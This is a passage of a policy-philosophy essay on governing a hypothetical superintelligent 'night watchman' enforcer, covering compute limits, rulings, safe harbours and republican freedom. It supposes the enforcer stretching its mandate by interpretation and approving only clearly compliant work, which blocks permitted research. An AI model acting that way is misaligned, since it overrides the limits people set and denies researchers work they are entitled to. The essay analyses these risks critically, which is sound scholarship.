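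The mandate could at least state the yearly reduction in advance, so that companies could plan for it. But if the reduction was based on a threefold yearly gain and the real gain was sixfold, the limit would be 32 times too high after five years. If the real gain was twofold, the limit would be nearly eight times too low. Progress may also be uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models. It also finds much smaller gains in small training runs than in large ones, so a schedule based on the largest models could be too strict for a university training small ones.

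### A ban on systems that could defeat the enforcer

The mandate could instead use a standard, such as forbidding "systems that could defeat the enforcer". If applied correctly, this would allow the weather model and forbid a small but dangerous system. It would need no amendment when algorithms improved. As the enforcer made itself more capable, it could also permit more capable systems.

Developers would find it very hard to apply this standard to their own systems. A system might be able to defeat the enforcer only if a government gave it an army, or if ten thousand copies worked together, and it's unclear whether "could" covers those cases. Developers also wouldn't know how strong the enforcer was. The enforcer could hardly tell them, since explaining why a system threatened it would reveal its weaknesses. Courts gradually clarify a standard by publishing the reasons for their decisions,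 but this one might remain vague however many cases the enforcer decided.

A company that would be ruined if it exceeded the enforcer's limit, and thought the limit could be anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations, might stop at 10²⁶. If the enforcer would have allowed 10²⁸, the company would have given up 99 per cent of the operations it was allowed, and would never find out that it could have used them.

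*Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert 2021) finds one advantage in the uncertainty of standards. If a state fails to enforce a clear rule, people learn that it may be too weak to do so and can start breaking the rule. Its inaction under a standard is harder to interpret, so they may keep complying. A superintelligent enforcer would seldom need this advantage, because it would seldom be too weak to enforce a rule.

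*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests a useful compromise, which is to keep a computation threshold as the trigger for a pause in AI development and adjust it using tests of what AI systems can do. The enforcer could similarly use its private judgement about danger to propose the next published limit, without stopping anyone below the current one. Somebody could still build a dangerous system before the limit changed.

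### How a narrow mandate grows

A clear limit on computation would keep the enforcer's influence narrow only if no vaguer duty covered the same people. The night watchman also has to prevent actions that would take away its ability to protect the world. Its creator has rival superintelligences in mind, but the duty could cover much more. A chip factory adds to what a rival could build, and encryption could hide a rival's work. A paper showing how to cut the computation needed for training by 90% could undermine the limit more than a hidden data centre would. The enforcer would then have a reason to restrict research on efficient algorithms, and scientists who expected this might avoid the subject long before any restriction.

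American constitutional law offers a precedent for this kind of growth. Congress may regulate commerce between the states. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court let it penalise an Ohio farmer for growing too much wheat, even if he used the extra wheat only on his own farm. The Court reasoned that if many farmers did the same, they would together affect the national market. The enforcer could use the same reasoning to bring efficiency research under its mandate without any change to the mandate's wording. One paper would be harmless, but thousands might enable a small company to build a rival superintelligence.

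The great powers could limit the enforcer's duty to a list of threats, such as attacks on its hardware, unauthorised changes to its goals and training runs above the published limit. A rival might then arise by a route that wasn't on the list. If the powers kept the duty broad instead, a cautious AI company would base its plans on that duty and pay less attention to the published limit.

### Settling the night watchman's ambiguities

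*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes settling foreseeable disputes in the text of the mandate. For example, the mandate might need an explicit exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China's agreement. The paper calls this sad but perhaps necessary. Taiwan and its allies would at least know in advance that they couldn't rely on the night watchman.

One proposal is to have a panel of people, AIs, or people with AI help settle disputes that nobody foresaw, interpreting the mandate as courts interpret statutes. A human panel could give laboratories a fair idea of what to expect if it published its reasons and followed its earlier decisions. People could also study the panellists' views. But a human panel would decide few cases, and new appointments could change its approach.

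The night watchman could also simulate a panel and do whatever its members would agree on. A simulated panel could answer thousands of hypothetical questions in a day, which no human panel could do, and the published answers would amount to a detailed rule book. But if the night watchman ran the simulation only when a dispute arose, laboratories would be less able to predict the outcome than they would be with a human panel. They couldn't run the simulation themselves, and the result might depend on which people the night watchman included and what it told them.

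The author also suggests that the night watchman do what would be "a fair bargain between the world powers", in proportion to their power, but thinks this should probably be specified better. Suppose China wants permission to hold exercises near Taiwan with 100 warships and the United States wants none allowed. On a simple reading, equal powers would settle on 50 ships. If China's share of their combined power rose to 60 per cent, the limit would rise to 60. Each government would have to guess how the night watchman measured power, and the limit would change even if nobody amended the mandate. Governments would also have a reason to build up their strength to get better interpretations, even though the night watchman is meant to keep the peace. The scientists whose work was at stake would have no share in the bargain.

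### A separate instruction for each actor

*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett 2017) predicts that technology will make the choice between rules and standards unnecessary. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called "micro-directives". Someone facing a legal choice would receive the command for her exact situation. A traffic light already does something like this, since a driver only has to see whether it is red or green, however complicated the system behind it.

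A virologist could describe her next experiment to the machine and learn at once whether it was allowed. She would no longer have to guess, so her restraint gap could disappear for that experiment. But research takes years, and she wouldn't know whether she would get approval again after she had hired staff and bought equipment. The machine would also need a threshold for how much risk to accept for the sake of research, because if its only goal were to prevent pandemics, it would do best to tell every virologist to stop.

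Endicott and Yeung object that micro-directives would replace law with "technological management". They argue that a state must treat people as capable of making their own decisions, and must act through officials who can give reasons. One of their examples is a proposal to use data about a dead person's tastes to distribute her property if she left no will. Extending the proposal to people who had made wills might satisfy their wishes more accurately. But it would take away their power to decide for themselves, and Endicott and Yeung think this power is what the law of wills should protect.

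They object to only some uses of the technology. They accept that a machine could assess driving tests or detect dangerously drunk drivers, but they would not let one decide who was fit to vote. By that reasoning, an instruction to leave out one dangerous step in an experiment seems acceptable. But if the night watchman told every diplomat which offers counted as extortion, it would be running the negotiation, even if every instruction was correct. The diplomats would have no restraint gap, because they would always know exactly where the line was, but they would have little left to decide.

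Personal instructions would also be hard to check. If the enforcer stopped one laboratory at 45 and let another reach 60, it could say that their circumstances differed, and neither laboratory could tell whether the enforcer had applied the same rule to both.

Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* describes a less intrusive use of computers. As software gets better at searching and predicting the law, people can forecast how a court will apply a standard, which reduces the disadvantage of standards. This would help laboratories less, because the enforcer would rarely act.

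### Rules that people can rely on

People will go close to a limit only if they can read it and expect it to stay where it is. The mandate's text would therefore have to be public, including any exceptions and the method for counting operations. The enforcer would also have to treat like cases alike and publish its decisions, so that anyone could compare them with the text. (Individual rulings could help with cases that the text left open.)

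The mandate would also need a clause permitting anything it did not forbid, even if that made enforcement harder. Otherwise, the duty to protect enforcement could gradually override the rest of the mandate. The night-watchman proposal includes a possible safeguard, in which one AI system decides what to do, another checks that the action is within the mandate, and a third carries it out. This would work better if different teams built the systems, because systems with the same training might misread the mandate in the same way.

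If the enforcer could not expand its mandate by interpretation, the mandate would not cover some new dangers, so people would need to know how the text could change. The proposal would require a consensus of the major powers for any change. It would not name them, because today's powers may not matter in a century. But "major power" is vague, and one government could block an urgent change. The mandate could let the enforcer forbid a new danger for 90 days. The ban would lapse after that unless the powers approved it, and the enforcer could not renew it without their consent, so laboratories that had stopped work would know when they could resume.

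## Safe harbours, advance rulings and no-action letters

However carefully the great powers wrote the mandate, some laboratories would be unsure whether it prohibited their work. Human authorities sometimes use safe harbours, advance rulings or no-action letters to reassure people in that position before they act.

### Who has to keep the promise

A safe harbour is a legal rule that guarantees that specified conduct will not be punished. American copyright law, for example, protects a website from paying damages for what its users upload if it removes material when a copyright owner complains and meets other conditions. The website doesn't have to ask for this protection, but a court may later find that it did not meet a condition.

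An advance ruling is a tax authority's answer to one taxpayer about a planned transaction. Butlak's *All's Fair in Love, War, and Taxes* uses the International Fiscal Association's definition, under which the ruling binds the authority towards the taxpayer who asked for it. In the United States, the taxpayer can rely on the ruling as long as she carries out the transaction much as she described it.

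In a no-action letter, an agency's staff write that they will not recommend enforcement against a particular plan. In 2014, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, sent one to a New Zealand university that wanted to run PredictIt, a market where people bet small sums on elections. They withdrew the letter in August 2022 and gave the market about six months to close. Traders sued, and in 2023 an appeals court let PredictIt stay open while the case continued, because the staff had not properly explained the withdrawal.

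| Device | Whom it binds | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour in a statute | Officials and courts | The legislature amends the statute |
| Advance tax ruling | The tax authority, towards the taxpayer who asked | The authority revokes it, usually only for the future |
| No-action letter | Nobody, strictly speaking | The staff change their minds |

### What an answer is worth

The laboratory in the earlier example thinks the line is probably near 60, with a spread of 10, and would lose 200 by crossing it. It stops at 39.6 and expects a payoff of 35.5. If the enforcer told the laboratory where the line was, it could go right up to the line and expect a payoff of 60. The enforcer's answer is therefore worth 24.5 to the laboratory.

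| Penalty | Spread | Expected payoff without an answer | With an answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 53.9 | 60.0 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 35.5 | 60.0 | 24.5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 27.3 | 60.0 | 32.7 |
| 60 | 20 | 41.4 | 61.5 | 20.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 0.1 |

An answer can also restrain a reckless laboratory. With a penalty of 60 and a spread of 20, the laboratory would go to 100 without knowing the line. If it knew the line, it would still get 40 by ignoring it, so it would respect any line above 40. There is an 84 per cent chance that the line is above 40.

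Real rulings are less useful than knowing the line, because they only approve or reject one proposal. If the laboratory in the second row could ask only one yes-or-no question, it would do best to ask about a scale of roughly 55. It would then expect 47.6, so the ruling would be worth about 12, half as much as knowing the line.

*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* reports that large, well-advised companies accept stricter rules in exchange for clarity. The example also shows why, since the laboratory would prefer any clear line above 35.5 to an uncertain one that was probably near 60.

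### Why taxpayers seldom ask

Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, found that American taxpayers seldom request advance rulings, despite their apparent value. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued 5,782 rulings in 1981 but only 1,436 in 2007, when taxpayers filed 79,479 internal appeals and 30,869 court cases.

The comparison with appeals exaggerates the puzzle, since many appeals are about whether someone paid an expense, which no ruling could have settled beforehand. The IRS also declines to rule on some subjects. Still, the number of rulings is small for such a large economy, and the fee and the wait explain only part of it. The fee reached $10,000 in 2007, and a formal ruling usually takes at least three months. But rulings were already fairly rare when they were free, before 1987, and officials often tell applicants the likely answer within 21 days.

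Givati's main explanation is that requesting a ruling draws the IRS's attention. The IRS audited about 1 per cent of individual tax returns in 2007, but it examines every transaction that a taxpayer asks about. It audits some large companies every year anyway, but its auditors may miss a doubtful item that a request would reveal. A taxpayer who expects an unfavourable ruling can withdraw the request, but the IRS then tells her local examiners how it was inclined to rule.

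The laboratory that ignored the line because the enforcer caught only one breach in ten would reason the same way. It expects 80 from ignoring the line. If asking led the enforcer to watch it closely, it would have to respect the line and would expect only 60, so it would not ask.

Taxpayers have other reasons not to request a ruling. The IRS publishes its rulings with the names removed. They cannot legally be cited as precedent, but lawyers and courts often cite them anyway, so a generous ruling for one taxpayer can cost the IRS revenue from many others. The IRS is therefore less willing to agree with a taxpayer in a ruling than in a private audit. Rulings also come from the national office, whose experts make fewer mistakes than local auditors. Taxpayers gain from mistakes because they can appeal those that hurt them and keep quiet about those that help them.

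Going ahead without asking for a ruling can even force the authority to concede. In one of Givati's examples, a deal would earn $100,000 before tax. The tax is either $20,000 or $80,000, with an 80 per cent chance that a court would choose the higher figure. The taxpayer could make $40,000 from a different deal. If she asks and the IRS says $80,000, she takes the other deal, because going to court would leave her with only $32,000 on average. But if she has already done the first deal, she will go to court, since paying the higher tax would leave her with $20,000. An IRS that fears losing and setting a damaging precedent may then accept the lower tax. A superintelligent enforcer would not have to answer to a court, so this tactic would rarely work against it.

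Givati infers these motives from taxpayers' incentives, not from a survey, but one exception supports his account. He expects taxpayers to request rulings when a mistake would be very expensive, as when a company splits off part of its business and wrongly assumes the split is tax-free. The company and its shareholders would both owe tax, and the shareholders might sue the managers. In 2007, the IRS issued 123 rulings on such splits and on transactions by private foundations, which also risk heavy penalties. Laboratories under a global enforcer would usually have a great deal to lose and little chance of escaping notice, so they would probably request rulings often.

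### Europe's flood of notifications

Under Regulation 17 of 1962, only the European Commission could exempt an agreement that restricted competition, and firms usually had to notify it of the agreement first. Notifying also protected them from fines while they waited for a decision. The Commission received far more notifications than it could handle, and by 1967 more than 37,000 cases had piled up.

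The Commission could make only a few formal decisions a year. It closed most of the other cases informally, often with a comfort letter, in which an official wrote that the Commission saw no reason to act. A firm might wait years for such a letter, which did not bind national courts and so was closer to a no-action letter than a ruling.

The notifications also revealed few serious breaches. In 35 years, the Commission banned only nine notified agreements about which nobody had complained. Firms that ran secret cartels had no reason to notify them. Regulation 1/2003 ended the notification system in May 2004. Firms now judge their own agreements, using published safe harbours such as the 30 per cent market-share threshold that Lang studied.

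American taxpayers avoid asking for rulings because a request exposes them to scrutiny, whereas European firms asked because they risked a fine if they didn't. The number of laboratories asking the enforcer for rulings would also depend on how it treated those that didn't ask.

### When a safe harbour becomes the rule

Safe harbours avoid backlogs because nobody has to apply, but people may treat the harbour's limit as the legal limit. If the enforcer guaranteed that it would never act against work at a scale of 45 or less, the laboratory that used to stop at 39.6 would expand to 45 and stop there. The line would still probably be near 60, leaving a restraint gap of about 15.

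American websites have treated the copyright safe harbour in much this way. A website that ignores a complaint may lose its protection and owe up to $150,000 for each work. If it removes lawful material in good faith, the statute protects it from the user's claims, as long as it follows certain steps. The user can object and get the material back after about two weeks, but few users object.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine. Almost 30 per cent were questionable. In about one request in 25, the material plainly did not match the work the complainant claimed to own. A questionable request may still be justified, and Google did not grant every request, so the figures don't show how much lawful material was removed. But some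 companies told the researchers they removed material even when they doubted the complaint, because they feared losing the safe harbour. Some also filtered uploads automatically, which the statute did not require.

A global enforcer could cause the same problem if it offered suppliers of synthetic DNA a safe harbour for refusing suspicious orders. It would do better to protect a supplier that screened an order properly and then filled it. The supplier could then accept doubtful but permitted orders without risking its business.

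### Audited AI developers in California

California legislators considered a safe harbour for AI developers and then dropped it. An early version of the bill SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by an AI model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025).

The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such immunity. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set up a system for designating expert auditors by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. If somebody sues a developer over harm, its audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

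AB 1405, a companion law enacted the same day, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The law does not protect the developers they audit. The auditor must give the developer a written report on any deficiencies and keep the supporting records for ten years.

A careful developer could use a clean audit as evidence in its defence, but one that suspected a problem might avoid an audit because a court could order it to give the report to the person suing it. Givati's taxpayers faced a similar risk in asking for an advance ruling. The immunity in the earlier bill would have removed much of that risk for developers, but also given them a reason to satisfy the certifying body and do nothing more.

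### Questions to a superintelligence

A superintelligent enforcer could answer thousands of laboratories at once, free of charge and without a backlog. It would already be watching them, so asking about work under way would draw little extra attention, and the main reason Givati gives for not asking would be much weaker.

But a question can reveal a plan before anybody has acted on it. If a virologist asked whether she could make a virus more contagious, the enforcer would learn that she was thinking about it and might watch her more closely for years. A government might not want to describe a military exercise if a panel that included its rivals helped to interpret the mandate. The mandate could forbid the enforcer from using questions against the people who ask them, but it would be hard to check whether the enforcer obeyed.

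Answers could also help people who wanted to evade the enforcer. A laboratory that could ask unlimited yes-or-no questions would need only seven to find a limit between 0 and 100 to within one unit, by halving the range each time. This would matter little for a published limit on computation, but an answer about a virus can be dangerous in itself. If the enforcer forbade one particular mutation, a terrorist would learn that the mutation probably worked. Refusing to answer would give the same hint, so the enforcer would have to refuse all questions about that kind of virus, including harmless ones, and the virologists who most needed a ruling might be unable to get one.

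Even when the enforcer did answer, it might be too cautious. Officials who wrongly approve a plan get the blame, so they often approve only plans that clearly comply. If the enforcer approved nothing within ten units of the line, a laboratory that asked would stop at 50 on average. That is better than 39.6, but the enforcer's caution would now cause the restraint gap.

A ruling would also have to last as long as the research. The IRS binds itself for several years when it agrees with a multinational company on how to price sales between the company's subsidiaries. An enforcer against catastrophe could not bind itself in this way, because somebody might discover that an approved experiment was dangerous. It could still promise never to punish a laboratory for work it had approved, and to pay for equipment that became useless if it withdrew its approval.

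Good rulings that were quick and free would create a different problem, because funders and insurers might start to demand one for every experiment. A university would have no reason to let a virologist proceed without one, and if she didn't ask, she would look as if she had something to hide. The mandate would still permit whatever it didn't forbid, but in practice she would need the enforcer's approval for each step, even for work that was clearly permitted. Similarly, European firms submitted thousands of harmless agreements under Regulation 17 because notifying was safer than relying on their own judgement.

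The mandate could state that nobody had to ask, but an insurer could still insist on it. The enforcer could reduce the number of questions by publishing each answer as a safe harbour, so that the next laboratory with a similar project could go ahead without asking. That laboratory would probably copy the approved project closely, and a scientist with a new idea would still have to ask.

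## Telling nominal from substantive autonomy

Suppose a virologist asks the enforcer about every experiment and always gets permission. Philosophers would disagree about whether she is free, because some judge freedom by how likely the enforcer is to interfere and others by whether it has the power to. Whether her autonomy is substantive also depends on which experiments she proposes, since she may never propose one the enforcer might dislike.

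### The kind master

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, is the best-known modern defender of the republican view that people can be made unfree by power that others hold over them but never use. In *Republicanism* (1997), he writes that one party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose it at will, without having to consider the interests or opinions of the people affected.

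The standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. The slave's freedom lasts only as long as the master's good mood. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, adds that the slave will probably adapt his conduct to the master's interests because he expects the master to interfere if he doesn't. This is Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, treated as a loss of freedom.

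Interference without domination is also possible. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates Pettit's view with a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she refuses him a drink that evening, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. The great powers would be in a position similar to the man's if they wrote the enforcer's mandate and could change it. A virologist in a small country would not, because other people would have authorized the enforcer to interfere with her.

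Pettit offers two tests of whether power is properly controlled. People must be able to contest a decision effectively if it doesn't answer to their interests or ideas. They must also be able to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference, which he calls the eyeball test. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, explain that total protection is impossible, so the eyeball test indicates how much is enough. The test counts only fear of the other party's ability to interfere, so someone might be nervous around a colleague whose vote decides her pay rise without failing it.

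### Power or probability

*Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think a person's freedom depends partly on how likely future interference is. On this view, a slave whose master is very unlikely to interfere would be fairly free. According to Goldwater, Carter and Kramer concede that their view makes the slave's unfreedom a matter of likelihood. Pettit rejects this because he thinks slaves are unfree however unlikely their masters are to interfere.

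Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower everybody but spends his days foraging and meditating alone. In Kramer's view, the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. Bostrom describes a singleton that nobody notices in daily life, which would be much like this giant.

Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers why Pettit's theory of freedom might agree with his and Kramer's about particular cases. The theories might be describing the same thing, or two things that usually occur together. Power and interference usually occur together among human masters, but a narrow enforcer would have more power than any master and be very unlikely to use it against any particular person. If it wrongly blocked one permitted experiment in 10,000, a virologist would be almost completely free by Carter and Kramer's standard, but by Pettit's she could be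 dominated in all 10,000.

Neither theory measures the restraint gap. The laboratory in the earlier example stops at 39.6, although it would still have an 84 per cent chance of being within the line if it worked at 50. Judged by probability, the laboratory has most of the freedom to work at 50, but it never does. A penalty ten times larger would push it back to 30.4 without changing the 84 per cent chance.

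### Whether anyone could be free in Pettit's sense

Simpson argues that nobody could be free from domination in the way Pettit proposes. Pettit relies on the state to protect people from one another, and on the people to control the state by being ready to resist it, if necessary by revolution. But citizens who can together overpower a government can also overpower any individual citizen.

In one of Simpson's examples, a slave has three masters. No one master can interfere with him, but any two can together. Even if all three are kind, he is safe only until two of them change their minds, and he would be wise to keep them all happy. Pettit doesn't accept kindness as protection, so by his standard the slave is unfree. Simpson thinks this standard would make everyone who lives among other people unfree. He concludes that freedom must be compatible with other people's power to interfere, and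 that it depends partly on their virtue.

Lovett and Pettit reply that a group must be able to coordinate, as well as be strong enough, to dominate someone. Suppose a woman jogs through a park, and any two of her neighbours could successfully attack her together. Two neighbours who wanted to do this would still lack the ability until each knew that the other was willing and they had a plan for meeting. In a healthy society, asking a neighbour to join in a mugging is risky. By contrast, white customers in a café in the segregated American South could dominate a Black customer without planning, because each knew that the others would help throw him out.

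This is a good answer to Simpson's claim that every possible group dominates us, but it doesn't help the enforcer, which would always be ready to act and would need no accomplice. Simpson's conclusion helps it more. If other people's good character can be enough to make us free, an enforcer's good design might be too. But Simpson also sympathizes with the view that the real wrong in slavery is the slave's inferior status, and good behaviour by the enforcer would not make people its equals.

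The night watchman would also end some domination. Many small states live beside a larger one that could invade them, and Hamilton notes that republican thinkers want to protect states from this kind of power. The night watchman would protect them, much as the police protect people from violent neighbours. Pettit would still ask who controlled the night watchman. A defender could answer that its power was justified even if it reduced freedom somewhat. *Domination and Enforcement* takes a similar position on the state, saying that if state enforcement is justifiable, this is "an unfortunate fact".

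### Pets of a superintelligence

In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, warned that people might never regain control from computers and would then live only as long as the machines allowed. With luck, he added, the machines might "keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be slavery even under a kind owner. Citizens can ultimately check a government by overthrowing it, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence. They would have good reason to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to the people who feed them, and would find it harder to plan because they would worry about how it might respond.

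Sparrow's prediction about pandering depends on what people could persuade the superintelligence to do. Flattering Soviet leaders could help a Finnish politician because those leaders cared who governed Finland. Flattery would be useless with an enforcer that could consider only whether an experiment was dangerous, although people might try it until they were sure it wouldn't work.

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) applies Sparrow's argument to God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could interfere with people, who could not control him, overthrow him or meet him as an equal. Anyone convinced by Sparrow should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck thinks people who want God to exist should instead question whether complete freedom is desirable.

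Luck imagines two futures in which people grow decadent with the help of a friendly superintelligence and decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against those interests and stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future, even though the AI dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as we can have while the right kind of agent can still stop us for the right reasons.

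Luck compares this to parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children, because removing it would deprive them of adequate care and intimacy. Luck admits that adults are not children, and is not very confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, say Luck's approach is highly problematic if we understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if we don't. Not understanding it would certainly be a serious difficulty, because people would struggle to tell whether it was the right kind of agent.

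Luck's superintelligence would also have a much vaguer mandate than the night watchman, since it could intervene whenever intervening was right. Luck expects it to see borderline cases more clearly than people do, but people would still have to guess its verdict. A narrow enforcer would have to tolerate some serious wrongs so that people could know when it would not intervene.

### Unable or merely unwilling

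An enforcer that could exceed its mandate but never wanted to would still be a master, though a benevolent one, whereas an enforcer unable to exceed it might not be. Sparrow writes that preserving human freedom would require an AI that "could not" act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

Sparrow doubts that anyone could build one. Designers might be unable to impose such limits on a superintelligence. If they succeeded, its fixed idea of human interests might differ from what people wanted. He also finds it unclear whether a system with such limits would be an agent at all, or genuinely intelligent.

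The doubt about agency is the least troubling. Luck points out that a decent person cannot form the desire to torture a child for fun, but is still an agent. An enforcer also does not have to be an agent to do its job. Hamilton describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will, though they may transmit the will of their creators. Simpson suggests that machines might one day protect people without intending to. He also notes that Pettit accepts a check inside the powerful party's own mind if it disables that party, as a phobia does. A man with a severe phobia of heights cannot follow someone onto a roof, however much he may want to.

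An enforcer that was unable to exceed its mandate could therefore escape Sparrow's argument, but only if the mandate was narrow. If it had to prevent "extortion", it could still decide what counted as extortion, and a trade negotiator would be subject to that decision. The limit would also have to hold as the night watchman improved itself, including in versions that nobody had yet imagined. And if the great powers could rewrite the mandate whenever they all agreed, they would dominate everyone else through it.

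People would also need to know that the enforcer was unable to overreach. Thirty years without overreach wouldn't prove this, because an enforcer that was able to overreach might not have done so yet. Only an inspection of its design could show whether it was able to. People who didn't trust the inspection might be free of domination by the enforcer and still have only nominal autonomy.

### States that are sovereign on paper

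Governments under an enforcer would still be legally sovereign. In *Hierarchy under Anarchy* (1995), the political scientists Alexander Wendt and Daniel Friedheim call it "informal empire" when one state controls another that is formally its equal. Their main case is East Germany, whose leaders relied on the Soviet Union to keep them in power. When Mikhail Gorbachev made clear in 1989 that Soviet troops would not rescue them, they soon lost control.

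Those leaders had good reason to support Soviet authority sincerely, because it protected them from their own people. A government's agreement is therefore poor evidence that its citizens are free. Some governments might welcome a global enforcer for the same reason, if its duty to prevent large-scale violence led it to disarm rebels.

David Lake gives a more favourable account of unequal relations between states in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). He argues that a dominant state can gain legitimate authority by providing an order that others value. In his study of the United States after the Second World War, its subordinate states tended to spend less on defence. A government with a reliable protector needs less military force of its own, so lower spending need not be a sign of submission. Armies might likewise shrink under the night watchman because states feel safer, rather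 than because they fear it.

In Lake's account, however, authority depends on a bargain, and subordinates can stop cooperating if the dominant state abuses its position. An enforcer that needed nobody's cooperation would lose nothing if subordinates stopped cooperating.

### Why agreement and fear look alike

A laboratory may avoid an experiment because it agrees with the enforcer or because it is afraid, and a frightened laboratory has a reason to say that it agrees. Hamilton describes a person who lavishes praise on a belligerent partner to avoid an outburst. A visitor might mistake the praise for affection. As Link found with China scholars, people can also grow so used to a taboo that they come to share it.

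An observer therefore learns little from restraint alone. Suppose the observer thinks a laboratory is as likely to be afraid as to agree with the limits. A laboratory that agrees would stay well below an unclear line 95 per cent of the time, and a frightened one 99 per cent of the time. The enforcer then clarifies the line without moving it, and the observer watches how the laboratory responds.

| What the observer sees | How likely if the laboratory agrees | How likely if it is afraid | Chance that it is afraid |
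|---|---|---|---|
| It stays well below an unclear line | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| It expands once the line is clear | 5% | 60% | 92% |
| It stays put once the line is clear | 95% | 40% | 30% |

The percentages in the middle columns are invented, and each row starts from even odds. Restraint barely changes the observer's opinion, but expansion after the clarification changes it a great deal.

### Observable tests

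Clarifying the line works best as a test of people who are unsure where it is. It would miss a laboratory that understood the published line but didn't believe the enforcer would respect it, because that laboratory would look content and not change its behavior. The observer would also have to allow for delay, since Finnish leaders waited almost a year to act on Gorbachev's signal that they were free to change course.

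A second test is whether people ever do things that the enforcer is known to dislike but has no authority to block. Suppose it advised laboratories against a permitted line of research, and a scientific academy with no power gave other laboratories the same advice. If 30 per cent ignored the academy and only 5 per cent ignored the enforcer, fear might explain the difference, but laboratories might also reasonably trust a superintelligence more. Researchers could reduce this problem by running the test on a matter of taste, such as the design of a public building, where the enforcer's intelligence gave it no special authority. Even then, a government might defy the enforcer over a building to look independent while deferring to it on everything important.

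Policies on permitted subjects should also continue to differ between countries. If governments that had long disagreed about gene editing all adopted the same cautious law soon after the enforcer arrived, fear would be one plausible explanation. They might also have copied a law that worked, or wanted to make trade easier. Differences wouldn't prove that governments were free, either. If the line was at 60, one government might stop at 20 and another at 40 because the first was more afraid.

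Pettit's demand for contestation suggests looking at whether people challenge the enforcer's decisions and sometimes get them reversed. Few challenges could mean that people were satisfied or frightened, and a high success rate might only mean that they brought only their strongest cases. It would be more revealing to see whether challengers who lost still got permission for other work and dared to challenge the enforcer again. People should also be able to change the mandate itself, since an authority can correct many small mistakes while refusing to reconsider a bad rule. Even a perfect record of appeals would not satisfy Pettit if the enforcer could abolish appeals at will.

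Finally, researchers could look for restraint on subjects outside the mandate. If novelists stopped making fun of the enforcer, or historians avoided writing about how it came to power, safety would not explain their caution. Finnish publishers' reluctance to print anti-Soviet books was a warning sign of this kind. The test is less useful on subjects close to the mandate, where a virologist may have good reasons to stay well within the limits, or her insurer may be the one holding her back. It could also give false reassurance, because novelists might mock the enforcer freely while virologists gave up half of their permitted work.
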